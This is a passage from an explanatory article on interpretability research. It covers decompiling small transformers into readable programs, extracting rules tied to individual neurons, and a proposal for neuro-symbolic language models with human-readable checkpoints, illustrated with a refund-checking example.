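Other researchers work in the opposite direction, from weights to programs. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) describes training a model to translate Tracr's weights back into code. According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Friedman and colleagues instead restricted a transformer during training so that they could convert it into a readable program afterwards.

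In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small transformers trained without such restrictions. They rewrote each transformer as an equivalent but complicated program, then changed parts of it to find a small piece that was enough to produce the behavior. This often gave a simple program when the transformer also worked on inputs longer than those in training. The tasks were algorithms and artificial languages, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot contains programs this simple.

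For larger models, researchers can attach rules to individual neurons. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) describes a method that switches neurons off to find those that affect a behavior, then learns rules that predict when they do. The method links each rule to neurons with a measured effect, but the model does not use the rules to compute its answers.

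#### Readable checkpoints

*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) proposes making only some steps of a language model, or checkpoints, readable. Ordinary neural networks would compute the steps in between. A checkpoint must have a meaning that people understand without extra tools, and changing its value must change the steps that follow. In a customer service system, for example, one checkpoint could hold the amount of a refund, which a person or program could inspect and correct before the system paid the customer.

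Yang argues that one checkpoint would not be enough to locate an error in a long computation, and that making every step readable would be too restrictive. Language models appear to store more concepts than they have dimensions by overlapping them, and giving each dimension a single meaning would sharply reduce how many concepts they could store.

A refund checkpoint would let a company block a $5,000 refund on a $50 order. But it would not show why the network produced that amount, and a reasonable amount could still come from bad reasoning. The checkpoints could also be subject to reasoning shortcuts. Yang's main example, the NLProlog system, connects logical proof steps with neural comparisons of text. It is closer to a cooperative system than to a compiled network, because its symbolic reasoner is a separate component.

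Yang's proposal includes no experiments, and it lists several obstacles to building such a model. The model would need symbols that cover everything people ask a language model to do. The Cyc project has tried to write down general knowledge by hand since the 1980s without reaching that breadth, and Yang suggests merging existing symbolic systems instead. Designers would also have to decide which steps should follow exact rules. A rule can determine whether a refund exceeds the price of an order, but neural networks are better than rules at judging whether a customer's message is a complaint, because that depends on how similar the message is to others.
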